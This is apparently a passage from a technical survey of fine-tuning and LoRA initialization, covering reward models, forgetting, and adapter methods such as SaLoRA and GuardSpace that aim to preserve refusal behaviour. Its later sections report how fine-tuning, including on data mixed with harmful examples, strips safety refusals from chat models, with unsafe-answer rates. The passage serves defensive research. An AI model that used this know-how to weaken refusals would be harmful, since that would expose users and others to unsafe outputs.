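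Freezing the pretrained model reduced performance to 0%, because its features were inadequate for controlling a robot. Driess and colleagues instead trained the pretrained model to predict movements as tokens, and let the new module use its features without sending gradients back. This preserved the model's ability to follow commands, and the earlier design needed 7.5 times as many training steps to clear a table similarly well. Mixing in ordinary image and text data also helped, even when they let the gradients through.

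*LabVLA* (2026) reports similar damage in a laboratory robot built on a 4-billion-weight model, and the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists gradient blocking as the remedy. However, blocking the gradients removes the influence of both the module's training loss and its random weights, so these results don't show how much of the damage comes from initialization.

### Reward models and chat models

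Among language models, the problem mainly affects classifiers and reward models. A reward model scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores. Developers usually build one by replacing a language model's output layer with a new layer that gives a single number. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained reward models from Gemma 2B on pairs of answers that people had ranked, then tested their accuracy on HHH-Alignment, a separate set of judgments about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

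| Training pairs | Frozen language model | Language model also trained | Also trained, with a text loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 68.8% | 65.1% | 71.9% |
| 40,000 | 68.6% | 70.3% | 78.7% |
| 400,000 | 66.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% |

With 8,000 pairs, training the whole model did worse than freezing most of it, as feature distortion predicts. With more data, training the whole model did better. The evidence for distortion is thin, since a second out-of-distribution test showed almost no difference at 8,000 pairs (67.6% against 67.7%). The method in the last column did best throughout. It keeps the original output layer alongside the new one and continues to train it on text, so the features must stay useful for generating text.

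Later evidence on language models is indirect and mixed. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compares two kinds of critic, which are models that predict how well an answer will turn out. A critic that generates its verdict was modestly better than a conventional scoring model on familiar problems, and had less than half the scoring model's error on AIME24, a set of harder competition problems. However, the two critics differ in more than their output layers. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) cites an opposite result, in which the reward model implied by DPO generalized less well than a standard one, even though DPO keeps the trained output layer. There still seems to be no direct test comparing a random output layer with one trained first on a large frozen reward model.

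A trained output layer doesn't guarantee stable features either. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that further training a finished reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one domain reversed its preferences in seven others. Narrow preference data of any kind moved the model's representations of sound and harmful answers closer together. Only harmful data then pushed the representations of the harmful answers to the side the output layer scores as good.

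Chat models keep their output layer too, so random output weights can't explain why some lost refusals in the experiments of Qi and colleagues and Guo and colleagues. The argument about initial error may still apply, because a chat model also starts with large errors if the new answers differ greatly from the ones it would have given.

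## How low-rank adapters are initialized and what difference it makes

LoRA also adds new weights to a trained model, but they don't have to cause large initial errors the way a new output layer does, because the product BA can start at zero. Many starting values of A and B make BA zero, and the choice among them affects which directions training changes first and how high the learning rate can be before training becomes unstable.

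### One matrix at zero

The standard start fills A with random numbers and B with zeros. Let G be the negative gradient for the full matrix W, so that a step of full fine-tuning would change W by ηG. The chain rule gives the corresponding steps for the adapter:

ΔB = ηGAᵀ

ΔA = ηBᵀG

A constant, α/r, usually multiplies BA, and it is 1 in the examples here. If A and B both started at zero, neither would ever change. If only B starts at zero, the first step changes the layer's weights by ηGAᵀA, so the random A determines which parts of the gradient reach the weights.

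The matrix W from the earlier example has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), and we fine-tune it on two training examples. The input (1, 0) should give (3, 3) but gives (3, 1), and the input (0, 1) should give (2, 3) but gives (1, 3). With half the squared error as the loss, G has rows (0, 1) and (2, 0). If the adapter has rank 1 and A happens to be (1, 1), the first step changes the weights by η times the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (2, 2). That step leaves the output on (1, −1) unchanged, whereas full fine-tuning would have changed it by η(−1, 2).

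A random A can also change outputs that full fine-tuning would have left alone. Suppose the only training input is (1, 1) and A is (1, 0). A maps both this input and the orthogonal input (1, −1) to 1, so whatever B learns from the first also changes the output on the second. For a single training example and a random A of rank r, the first step typically changes the output on an orthogonal input of the same length 1/√r times as much as on the training input, which is a quarter at rank 16 and a sixteenth at rank 256. The nearest-solution guarantee for linear models therefore doesn't carry over to standard LoRA, even with plain gradient descent.

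If A starts at zero and B is random, fine-tuning a single layer doesn't change its output on any input orthogonal to the inputs it receives from the new data. The rows of A are combinations of those inputs, so they never acquire a component along an orthogonal one. This may be a reason to prefer the reversed start, but that start has a practical drawback.

### Why the position of the zero changes the learning rate

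In *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics*, Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024) compared the two initializations and found that the standard one performed better on average. Their explanation concerns very wide layers trained with Adam, which changes each weight by roughly the learning rate η at each step.

Suppose a layer has n inputs, each of size about 1. Adam's steps follow the signs of these inputs, so the changes across a row of A add up, and one step with learning rate η changes Ax by about ηn. In the reversed start, B already has entries of ordinary size and passes this change on to the output. To keep the change in the output from growing with n, η can be no larger than about 1/n, but at that rate B is hardly trained.

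In the standard initialization, B starts at zero and reaches only about η after one step. The adapter's output is then about η(1 + ηn), which stays bounded as long as η is no larger than about 1/√n. For a layer of width 4,096, 1/√n is 64 times larger than 1/n. The theory leaves out constant factors, so the ratio may differ in practice, but it should grow with the width. At the higher learning rate, Ax becomes large inside the adapter while the output BAx remains moderate, which Hayou and colleagues call internal instability. They derive these results for one training example and one trainable adapter.

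The reversed start can work as well if the two matrices have different learning rates. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Zero Initialization*, point out that the existing method LoRA+ achieves this by scaling A's rate in proportion to 1/n and keeping B's constant.

Li, Luo and colleagues propose starting both matrices at random nonzero values. When B starts at zero, the effect of training A depends on the change in A multiplied by the current size of B, and both are proportional to the learning rate. A learning rate ten times too low therefore makes this effect a hundred times smaller. If B starts at a large enough nonzero value, the effect shrinks only tenfold. They found that nonzero starts gave better accuracy, particularly at low learning rates, which occur in most runs because the rate usually decays toward the end.

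The drawback is that BA is no longer zero at the start, so the model begins with random noise added to its weights. Over a broad range of noise levels, this didn't lower accuracy on the new task, and the paper concludes that fine-tuning needn't start strictly from the pretrained model. The result supports that conclusion only for the new task. Training corrects the noise only where it causes errors on the new data, so noise in directions that the new data don't test stays in the model. A developer who wants to preserve old behavior therefore has a good reason to remove the noise before training.

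### Starts taken from the model or the gradient

The residual matrix removes it exactly. Instead of freezing W, the developer freezes

W_res = W − B₀A₀

where B₀ and A₀ are the adapter's starting values. The layer computes W_res x + BAx, which equals Wx before the first step. This makes it possible to start A and B anywhere, and several methods use the freedom to give the adapter directions that already matter. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, describe four of the best known:

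- PiSSA uses singular value decomposition and gives the adapter the r strongest pieces of W. It splits each singular value evenly, so that A and B each get its square root.
- MiLoRA gives the adapter the r weakest pieces.
- OLoRA uses the QR decomposition, which writes W as a matrix Q with perpendicular columns of length 1 times a matrix R with zeros below its diagonal. B takes the first r columns of Q, and A takes the first r rows of R.
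- LoRA-GA decomposes G, computed on a sample of the new data, instead of W. A takes the r strongest input directions of G, and B takes the output directions ranked r + 1 to 2r.

The table applies them to the example at rank 1. B is a column and A is a row, and each matrix appears as its two rows. The last column omits a small term in η².

| Start | B | A | Frozen matrix | First change in the weights, divided by η |
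|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (3, 1), (1, 3) | (1, 1), (2, 2) |
| Reversed | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (3, 1), (1, 3) | (2, 1), (2, 1) |
| PiSSA | (1.41, 1.41) | (1.41, 1.41) | (1, −1), (−1, 1) | (6, 4), (8, 6) |
| MiLoRA | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (2, 2), (2, 2) | (−3, 2), (4, −3) |
| OLoRA | (0.95, 0.32) | (3.16, 1.90) | (0, −0.8), (0, 2.4) | (6.6, 4.5), (20.2, 12.3) |
| LoRA-GA | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 1), (1, 3) | (0, 1), (2, 0) |

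LoRA-GA exactly reproduces the full fine-tuning step here because its unusual choice of output directions lets a rank-1 adapter cover two components of the gradient. Training B captures the strongest component, and training A captures the next strongest.

PiSSA and MiLoRA differ most on (1, 1), the input that W amplifies most. PiSSA's first step changes the output on that input by η(10, 14), while MiLoRA's changes it by only η(−1, 1). If old abilities rely on the strongest directions of W, MiLoRA should disturb them less at first. But old inputs don't necessarily use those directions, and other initializations, such as CorDA, LoRA-Null and SaLoRA, are based on data that helps identify what to protect.

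Freezing a piece of W doesn't protect it either. Under MiLoRA, the strong piece with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) stays in the frozen matrix, but the adapter could learn a product with rows (−2, −2) and (−2, −2), which would cancel it. The starting point only makes some changes easier than others. Methods with a residual matrix can also make changes of higher rank than standard LoRA can, because the total change to the layer is BA − B₀A₀, which has rank up to 2r instead of r.

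### How much survives a fair comparison

The papers that introduced such variants reported large gains, such as about 10 points on school mathematics for PiSSA. Lee and colleagues checked 64 publications on LoRA variants and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. Only one tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank together. They then compared nine variants, including all four methods above, with standard LoRA, tuning the learning rate separately for each.

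The gains nearly vanished. On Qwen3-0.6B trained on mathematics, the best and worst of the ten methods were 0.84 points apart. For a smaller set of methods on larger models, the gap was 0.43 points on mathematics and 1.75 on code for Llama-2-7B, and 1.81 on mathematics for Llama-2-13B. Some differences depended on rank. On Gemma-3-1B, PiSSA trailed standard LoRA by up to 1.67 points at low ranks but led by 0.33 at rank 256, while MiLoRA showed the opposite trend.

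What did differ was the best learning rate. The table below shows Gemma-3-1B's accuracy on mathematics at rank 128 with 128 examples per step.

| Learning rate | Standard LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000036 | 9.4% | 14.4% |
| 0.00011 | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| 0.00036 | 18.6% | 20.7% |
| 0.0011 | 20.3% | 16.9% |

PiSSA scores 5 points higher at the lowest of these rates, but the two methods differ by about 0.3 points when each uses its best rate. Testing only at the lowest rate would therefore exaggerate the difference between them.

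Lee and colleagues attribute the different learning rates to curvature. A step that is too large for the steepest curvature of the loss overshoots, so the best learning rate should be roughly inversely proportional to that curvature at the start. An adapter with one weight in each matrix, a and b, shows how the start affects curvature. For an input of 1 and a small error, the curvature of the squared loss is a² + b². A standard start with a = 1 and b = 0 gives a curvature of 1. If PiSSA takes over a singular value of 4, a and b both start at 2 and the curvature is 8. The highest stable learning rate, 2 divided by the curvature, therefore drops from 2 to 0.25.

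The measurements on Qwen3-0.6B roughly agree, with sharper initializations mostly needing lower learning rates, though only in approximate proportion. For the matrices that compute attention queries, PiSSA's sharpness was about 10 times that of standard LoRA, and its best learning rate was 10 times lower. OLoRA and LoRA-GA had up to 100 times the sharpness, with a best rate 18 times lower. MiLoRA and the initialization with two random matrices had about twice the sharpness, with best rates 3.2 and 1.8 times lower, respectively.

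All of these comparisons measure accuracy on the task being learned, so they don't show whether the variants differ in forgetting. Lee and colleagues name forgetting as a separate criterion on which some variants, including MiLoRA, might still have an advantage. The curvature result suggests a risk in switching from standard LoRA to PiSSA without changing the learning rate. Doing so in effect trains the model much harder, which usually means more forgetting.

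Learning rates remain a problem for newer proposals. *TaRA* (Kim and Park, 2026) uses an initialization intended to preserve the directions that matter most to the gradients of full fine-tuning. It multiplies W on one side by the covariance of the layer's inputs, which records how strongly each input direction varies, and on the other by the covariance of the gradients. It then takes the largest singular components of the result and undoes the two multiplications. On Llama-2-7B at rank 64, TaRA averaged 31.4% on five tests of mathematics and code, compared with 29.0% for PiSSA, 23.5% for standard LoRA and 33.7% for full fine-tuning.

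Kim and Park report selecting the best learning rate, following the settings of an earlier paper, yet all four of these results use the same rate of 0.00004. Standard LoRA did so badly on Gemma-3-1B at a similar rate that TaRA's 8-point lead over it here may mostly reflect a rate that was too low for standard LoRA. TaRA's lead over PiSSA is harder to dismiss, since both start from large nonzero matrices. LoRA-One, another initialization based on gradients, is a better candidate for a real gain. Lee and colleagues cite its improvement of about 2 points on Llama models as one found with a thorough search of learning rates.

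Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid the residual matrix in *TLoRA* because, they argue, it requires developers to either store a second set of weights or reconstruct the starting point later. They set A to the strongest input directions of the product of W and the covariance of the new task's inputs, freeze it, and train only B, which starts at zero. They also give higher ranks to the layers that seem most important for the task. On five language-understanding tasks with the T5-base model, *TLoRA* scored 86.0% on average, more than any method they compared it with.

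If A is frozen, the layer's output stays the same for any input orthogonal to all of A's rows, whatever B learns and whichever optimizer trains it. Lin and colleagues don't pursue this guarantee, which none of the initializations with a trainable A offers. But TLoRA fills A with the directions that the new task activates most, and many old behaviors probably use those directions too in ordinary text. To protect old behaviors, a developer would have to fill A with directions that those behaviors barely use.

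### Does LoRA forget less than full fine-tuning?

If initialization matters so little for learning, the larger question is whether LoRA itself preserves more than full fine-tuning. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), the paper usually cited on this, found that it does on Llama-2-7B, measuring retention by average accuracy on three tests of commonsense and science. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, average accuracy was 0.617 with LoRA at rank 256 and 0.545 with full fine-tuning. After training on coding instructions, it was 0.509 with LoRA at rank 64 and 0.414 with full fine-tuning.

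LoRA's advantage almost disappeared on mathematics. At rank 256, it scored 0.616 after 20 billion tokens, while full fine-tuning scored 0.613 after 16 billion. After 16 passes over mathematical instructions, the scores were 0.567 for LoRA and 0.559 for full fine-tuning. Forgetting was mildest for the large mathematical text collection, which consists mostly of English sentences. This is consistent with the view that new data cause less forgetting when they resemble what the model already predicts well.

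The difficulty with this evidence is that, as the title indicates, LoRA also learns less. A method that learns less changes the model less, so it should forget less for that reason alone. Liu and colleagues, whose work on matching optimizers came up earlier, addressed this by comparing ranges of learning rates and stopping points. When they used only the rate that was best for learning, they reproduced the earlier result. When they included lower rates, full fine-tuning with the pretraining optimizer did better. In their GPT-2 experiments, for every LoRA checkpoint there was a fully fine-tuned one that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. The same pattern held for Llama-2-7B trained on mathematics. Higher-rank adapters generally gave a better trade-off than lower-rank ones, the opposite of what one would expect if low rank protected against forgetting.

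Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) found results more favorable to LoRA in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks until LoRA and full fine-tuning reached the same accuracy, and full fine-tuning damaged the model's predictions on its pretraining text more. But this result depended on LoRA's settings. With other choices of learning rate and α, LoRA reached nearly the same accuracy on the new task but forgot more than full fine-tuning did.

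"LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence" traced much of LoRA's forgetting to intruder dimensions, which are singular directions of the fine-tuned matrix that don't resemble any singular direction of the pretrained one. This is hardly possible in two dimensions, but in 100 dimensions a vector made of equal parts of all the original directions has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with each of them. Full fine-tuning almost never produced an intruder dimension among the ten strongest directions in a matrix, while LoRA produced many. Intruder dimensions became rarer at high ranks, and an adapter of rank 2,048 trained on mathematics had none.

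Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank the singular values of intruder dimensions after training to show that these dimensions cause forgetting and don't merely accompany it. Predictions on the pretraining text improved a lot, and accuracy on the new task fell only slightly. Palit and colleagues similarly recovered hidden facts by subtracting the strongest component of the change in each matrix. In both cases, a small part of the update had caused much of the damage and contributed little to the new task.

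The adapter's initialization seems to have limited influence here. The random seed for A did not affect the structure, and PiSSA produced intruder dimensions much like those of standard LoRA. Training only B produced fewer intruder dimensions, which is some evidence for freezing A. Intruder dimensions also accumulate when a developer fine-tunes a model on one task after another, and in that setting LoRA tended to forget more of the earlier tasks than full fine-tuning did.

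A third way to compare the methods is to count individual questions. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions from four multiple-choice collections and trained it on those it got wrong. They then counted how many of these it learned and how many questions it had answered correctly before training but now got wrong.

| Collection | Learned, full fine-tuning | Learned, LoRA | Forgotten, full fine-tuning | Forgotten, LoRA |
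|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 168 | 168 | 188 | 176 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 191 | 193 | 264 | 286 |
| ARC-C (school science) | 104 | 104 | 88 | 79 |
| CSQA (commonsense) | 86 | 86 | 163 | 164 |
| Total | 549 | 551 | 703 | 705 |

When the methods learn the same amount, LoRA has no advantage in retention. However, the old questions came from the same collections as the new ones, so they had the same format and overlapped heavily with the training data. This is a harder test of retention than the one in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, which measured old abilities far from the new task.

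Yang, Zhan and colleagues also used an unusual optimizer for this comparison, SGD, and only one LoRA setting, rank 16. When they fully fine-tuned the same model on MedQA with Adam, it learned all 704 new questions and forgot only 181 old ones. The SGD run in the table forgot more old questions and learned about a quarter as many new ones, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that SGD does disproportionate damage. The table shows that low rank doesn't prevent forgetting, but it is weak evidence of how LoRA and full fine-tuning compare at the settings people normally use.

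LoRA may be more useful when the fine-tuning optimizer differs from the one used in pretraining. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, pretrained two language models with 561 million weights, one with Adam and one with Muon, and fine-tuned each with both optimizers on encyclopedia articles. Switching optimizers made predictions on new articles worse, but LoRA reduced this penalty by 78% for the model pretrained with Adam and by 39% for the one pretrained with Muon. They prove that, in a simplified linear version of the problem, the worst possible penalty grows with the adapter's rank and disappears at rank 1. They explain the penalty as damage to pretrained knowledge, although these figures measure performance on the new articles.

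LoRA often causes less forgetting than full fine-tuning at the settings developers use by default, but full fine-tuning with a low learning rate can do as well or better. The experiments as a whole therefore don't support treating LoRA as a safeguard against forgetting.

### When low rank protects old features

*A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning* (Marchetta, Alessandroni et al., 2026) uses a solvable model to help explain why the results vary so much. In the model, a two-layer network learns one task with SGD and then a second with LoRA. A fixed "teacher" network with five features defines the correct answers for each task, and the learner has ten hidden units, enough for both. It has a separate output layer for each task, and the first stays frozen during the second task, so any forgetting must come from changes in the shared features. In the limit of very many inputs, the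 researchers can calculate the errors on both tasks throughout training.

In one teacher-student study, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning only if training on the first task stopped before the hidden units specialized, meaning before any unit had settled on one particular feature of the first teacher. Once the units have specialized, the adapter reuses them for the new task, and LoRA forgets as much as full fine-tuning does. Two checkpoints could therefore respond differently to the same adapter because one was trained for longer.

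Raising the adapter's rank improved performance on the new task only up to rank 5, the number of features the new teacher has, but forgetting kept increasing beyond that. Past rank 5, the adapter had nothing more to learn but had more ways to alter old features. This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, who saw better trade-offs at higher ranks, but their new tasks may have needed more rank than their adapters had. In networks that hadn't specialized, forgetting was worst when the tasks were moderately similar, because the new task changes the features the old task uses and needs them to be different.

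Low rank limits how many directions an adapter can change, but it doesn't keep the adapter from changing the important ones. Marchetta and colleagues showed this by adding a mask. They ranked the hidden units by the size of their weights in the old output layer, froze the most important half and trained the adapter on the rest. At equal progress on the new task, this reduced forgetting considerably, even in specialized networks. Freezing random units or the least important ones gave much worse results.

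They repeated the comparison on a ResNet-18 trained first on 50 classes of CIFAR-100 photographs and then on ten new ones. At equal progress, full fine-tuning caused the most forgetting, LoRA caused less, and LoRA with the mask caused the least. Without the mask, the share of the update that went to the channels most important for the old classes was no lower than chance at any rank. The theory covers only a small network and initializes A to zero, whereas standard LoRA initializes B to zero, so its details may not apply to standard LoRA in a language model.

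Safety training often weakens the reasoning of models that already reason well. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three DeepSeek-R1 models of 7 to 14 billion weights to refuse harmful requests. Full fine-tuning made the models safer but worse at mathematics, science and code. LoRA made them about as safe and kept their reasoning close to its original level, with slight losses in some cases and small gains in others.

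An adapter of rank 1 was enough to teach the behavior, and on the 14-billion-weight model it gave the best trade-off on competition mathematics and nearly the best on science questions. Full fine-tuning had changed most layers in dozens of directions to teach the same behavior, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that the unnecessary changes interfered with reasoning. Their comparison includes checkpoints from every pass over the data. The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that it should also include full fine-tuning at lower learning rates, which might close part of the gap.

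For a linear regression model, Xue and Mirzasoleiman show that the damage to an old ability is roughly proportional to

(adapter rank − rank the new task needs) ÷ dimension of the old ability

If the new task needs rank 1, an adapter of rank 16 has 15 surplus ranks. That surplus equals 1.5% of the dimensions of an old ability that occupies 1,000, but 30% for one that occupies 50. Complex reasoning presumably occupies many dimensions, so it can withstand a surplus. The researchers also tried safety training on a model tuned to follow instructions, an ability they expected to occupy fewer dimensions, and LoRA's advantage disappeared.

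Earlier work that Xue and Mirzasoleiman cite suggests that refusal depends on only a few directions inside a model. If so, the same formula implies that refusal is easy to add with a small adapter, but that even a little surplus rank could weaken it and make the model less safe when someone later uses LoRA to teach the model something else.

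## Adapter initializations designed to protect knowledge and safety

An adapter should disturb an old ability less if it acts mainly on input directions that the ability barely uses. The weights alone aren't enough to identify those directions, because a layer may strongly amplify a direction that old inputs seldom contain. Several methods run a few hundred examples of the old behavior through the model before fine-tuning and record the inputs that reach each layer. Some use this record only to initialize the adapter, while others also use it to restrict what the adapter can learn throughout training. For refusal, the restriction seems to matter far more than the initialization.

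### CorDA: ranking the pieces of a matrix by use

MiLoRA trains the weakest pieces of W and freezes the rest. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CorDA*, do something similar but judge each piece by how much it contributes on sampled inputs. For each layer, the method works as follows:

1. Run 256 questions from a question-answering collection through the model, and store the inputs that reach the layer as the columns of a matrix X.
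2. Calculate C = XXᵀ, which is large along the directions that these inputs use heavily.
3. Apply singular value decomposition to WC instead of W.
4. Multiply every piece by the inverse of C, so that the pieces add up to W again.
5. Give the r weakest pieces to the adapter, with each singular value split evenly between A and B, and freeze the rest.

The matrix W with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) stretches (1, 1) by 4 and (1, −1) by 2. Suppose the old questions mostly produce inputs along (1, −1), so that C multiplies that direction by 10 and (1, 1) by only 1. Then WC has singular values of 20 for (1, −1) and 4 for (1, 1), which reverses the ranking. CorDA freezes the piece with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) and trains the piece with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2). MiLoRA decomposes only W, so it would train the (1, −1) piece, which processes most of the input from the old questions.

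The researchers checked this ranking without fine-tuning by deleting the 1,024 weakest pieces from every layer of LLaMA-2-7B. When they ranked the pieces using both W and sampled text, the model still predicted similar text almost as well as before, but its predictions collapsed when they used W alone.

CorDA has a second mode, which samples the new task instead and trains the strongest pieces. After training on mathematics, this mode scored 53.9% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, compared with 44.6% for the protective mode. A developer therefore has to choose between learning and protection. *SC-LoRA* (Luo, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an initialization meant to serve both aims.

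### LoRA-Null: directions that old inputs don't contain

*LoRA-Null* (Tang, Liu et al., 2025) collects the same kind of sample but decomposes X itself. Directions with a singular value of zero are absent from all the sampled inputs and make up what the paper calls the null space of X. In practice, the method takes the r directions with the smallest singular values, even if those values are not exactly zero. It projects W onto these directions, decomposes the result, and splits it into B₀ and A. The frozen matrix is the residual W − B₀A. Every row of A lies in the span of the chosen directions, so AX is approximately zero.

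Suppose AX is exactly zero, and fine-tuning changes B₀ into some other matrix B while A stays fixed. The layer's output on the sampled inputs is then

(W − B₀A + BA)X = WX + (B − B₀)AX = WX

The old output therefore survives for any B, which is the guarantee that any frozen A gives for inputs orthogonal to its rows. If A also trains and ends at A + ΔA, the output becomes

(W − B₀A + B(A + ΔA))X = WX + BΔAX

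With plain gradient descent, the rows of ΔA are linear combinations of the new task's inputs. The extra term is therefore zero for every B only if the new inputs are orthogonal to the sampled ones, which is rarely true of ordinary text.

In the small example, if (1, −1) is the only sampled input, LoRA-Null and CorDA give the same initialization, with A and B₀ both equal to (1.41, 1.41). One training step on the two examples from the last section changes the output on (1, −1) by η(2, 2), plus a small term in η². All of this change comes from training A, so it is zero if A is frozen. MiLoRA's first step would change the same output by η(−5, 7).

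Tang and colleagues offer two versions, one that trains both A and B (version 1) and one that trains only B (version 2). Version 2's guarantee extends through the network because a layer whose outputs don't change passes the same inputs to the next layer. But the smallest singular values of X aren't exactly zero, so every layer adds a small error, and these errors can build up. A higher rank also adds directions that the old inputs use.

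AAAI published a later version of the paper in March 2026, retitled *Put the Space of LoRA Initialization to the Extreme* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026). This version argues that the null space of the activations X contains less pretrained knowledge than the null space of the weights W, which supports choosing directions from X instead of W.

### How much knowledge survives

For the first version of the paper, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 100,000 mathematics examples. They used 256 factual questions from NQ Open to represent the knowledge they wanted to keep. They then tested the model on GSM8K and on two sets of factual questions, NQ Open and TriviaQA.

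| Method | TriviaQA | NQ Open | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 52.5% | 18.8% | not reported |
| Full fine-tuning | 46.6% | 3.2% | 50.6% |
| Standard LoRA | 46.0% | 1.2% | 43.0% |
| PiSSA | 43.7% | 2.3% | 51.7% |
| MiLoRA | 47.0% | 3.7% | 41.5% |
| CorDA | 49.0% | 7.2% | 41.5% |
| Random A, frozen | 45.5% | 3.4% | 35.9% |
| LoRA-Null, version 1 | 50.0% | 8.0% | 44.4% |
| LoRA-Null, version 2 | 51.2% | 9.7% | 45.0% |

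The two rows with a frozen A use rank 235, so they have as many trainable weights as the other adapters do at rank 128. At rank 128, version 2 kept about as much knowledge but reached only 39.7% on GSM8K.

Version 2 kept more knowledge than standard LoRA and learned slightly more mathematics, so learning less can't explain why it forgot less. A random frozen A learned less than version 2 and forgot more, so the choice of directions mattered as well as the freezing. On newer models, version 2 compares less favorably with the random frozen A. After mathematics training on LLaMA-3.1-8B at rank 128, TriviaQA accuracy fell from 61.5% to 60.2% with the random frozen A and to 59.3% with version 2. Version 2 still learned more mathematics, scoring 72.7% on GSM8K against 70.5%.

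With every method, LLaMA-2-7B lost about half or more of its NQ Open score, even though the protected sample came from that collection. Some of the drop may have occurred because mathematics training changed how the model phrased its answers, not because it lost knowledge, since NQ Open scoring accepts only exact matches. When Tang and colleagues fully fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B on general instructions, its NQ Open score rose from 7.8% to 15.4%, while its TriviaQA score fell from 61.5% to 54.6%. The instruction data are unlikely to have taught the model enough new facts to explain the NQ Open gain.

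The results also vary between laboratories. When Yang and colleagues trained the same model on the same mathematics collection, CorDA beat LoRA on TriviaQA by only 0.1 points (44.3% against 44.2%), compared with 3 points in the table. Its advantage on NQ Open was larger, at 7.5 points (9.4% against 1.9%). The NQ Open score before training also differed, at 15.0% instead of 18.8%. On LLaMA-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, CorDA's advantage on NQ Open was only about 0.9 points. A lead of one or two points in any one of these experiments is therefore weak evidence that one initialization preserves more than another.

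### SaLoRA: restricting the adapter's output

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, apply a related idea to refusal. They feed about 300 harmful prompts with safe responses through the model, and collect the outputs WX of each layer instead of its inputs. Singular value decomposition gives the 32 strongest output directions, U, and the method builds the fixed matrix

P = I − UUᵀ

which removes any component along those directions. The layer then computes W′x + PBAx, where W′ is the residual matrix W − PB₀A₀. However A and B change, the adapter can't add anything along U.

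SaLoRA's protection is weaker than that of a frozen A in the null space. Suppose a harmful prompt produces the input (1, −1) in the small example, so the original output is (2, −2). SaLoRA prevents the adapter from changing the output's component along (1, −1), but the output may still move to (3, −1). If refusal depends on a later layer subtracting the second number from the first, the result is 4 in both cases. If it depends on their sum, the result changes from 0 to 2. SaLoRA therefore protects refusal only if later layers compute it from the output's components along the directions in U.

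The projection also makes the new task harder to learn, so Li, Si and colleagues add an initialization based on that task. They start A and B from the strongest pieces of W, as PiSSA does, but project B onto the output directions that are most active on the new data.

The researchers fine-tuned four chat models on Alpaca for one pass at a learning rate of 0.0002. Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe text, judged the answers to harmful prompts. These are the shares of unsafe answers at rank 16:

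| Method | Llama-2-chat-7B | Llama-2-chat-13B | Llama-3.1-Instruct-8B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 47.8% |
| Standard LoRA | 23.7% | 15.7% | 11.7% | 82.5% |
| PiSSA | 31.7% | 17.4% | 13.8% | 83.3% |
| Safe LoRA | 15.7% | 10.1% | 8.5% | 63.0% |
| SaLoRA | 3.5% | 2.9% | 2.9% | 31.7% |

Safe LoRA, an older defense, acts after training by projecting the finished update onto directions in which the chat model differs from the base model. SaLoRA did much better on all four models and even left Mistral safer than it was before fine-tuning. Preservation alone can't explain Mistral's improvement, and Li, Si and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning weakened other features, which made the safety features relatively stronger.

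Most of SaLoRA's protection probably comes from its projection rather than its initialization. When the researchers replaced their initialization with LoRA's usual one, accuracy on commonsense questions fell below that of standard LoRA, so the initialization helps the model learn. They give no harmful rates for that version, but the initialization closely resembles PiSSA's, and PiSSA had the highest harmful rate in the table for all four models.

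### GuardSpace: separating the start from the constraint

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, tested the two parts separately. Their method, GuardSpace, starts the adapter as CorDA does, but ranks the pieces of W using 520 harmful prompts from the AdvBench collection, so that the adapter receives the pieces least involved in processing such prompts. It also builds a fixed projector Q onto the null space of inputs from a second set of 520 prompts. The layer computes

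(W − B₀A₀Q)x + BAQx

For a protected input x, Qx is zero, so the output is Wx however A and B change during training. GuardSpace can therefore train both matrices and keep the guarantee that LoRA-Null gets by freezing A.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K with 10% harmful examples mixed in. Before fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe answers to 2.4% of harmful prompts.

| Adapter start | Projector | Unsafe answers | GSM8K accuracy |
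|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | No | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Pieces least used by harmful prompts | No | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| Standard | Yes | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| Pieces least used by harmful prompts | Yes | 3.6% | 28.0% |

The special initialization alone reduced unsafe answers by 4 points, while the projector alone reduced them by about 51. The initialization did help the model learn mathematics, much as SaLoRA's helped with commonsense questions.

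The special initialization seems to have selected pieces that refusal doesn't need, but training them still destroyed refusal. When Zhang and colleagues deleted up to 1,024 of these pieces from each layer, without fine-tuning, the model still answered only about 2% to 5% of harmful prompts. As with LoRA-Null's version 1, an adapter that starts in harmless directions can learn to act on other inputs.

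The damage also took time to appear. On a different set of harmful prompts, the attack success rate without the projector rose sharply after six or seven passes over the data, to above 20%. With the projector, it stayed near its starting level for all eight passes. A short training run could therefore wrongly suggest that a good starting point gives lasting protection.

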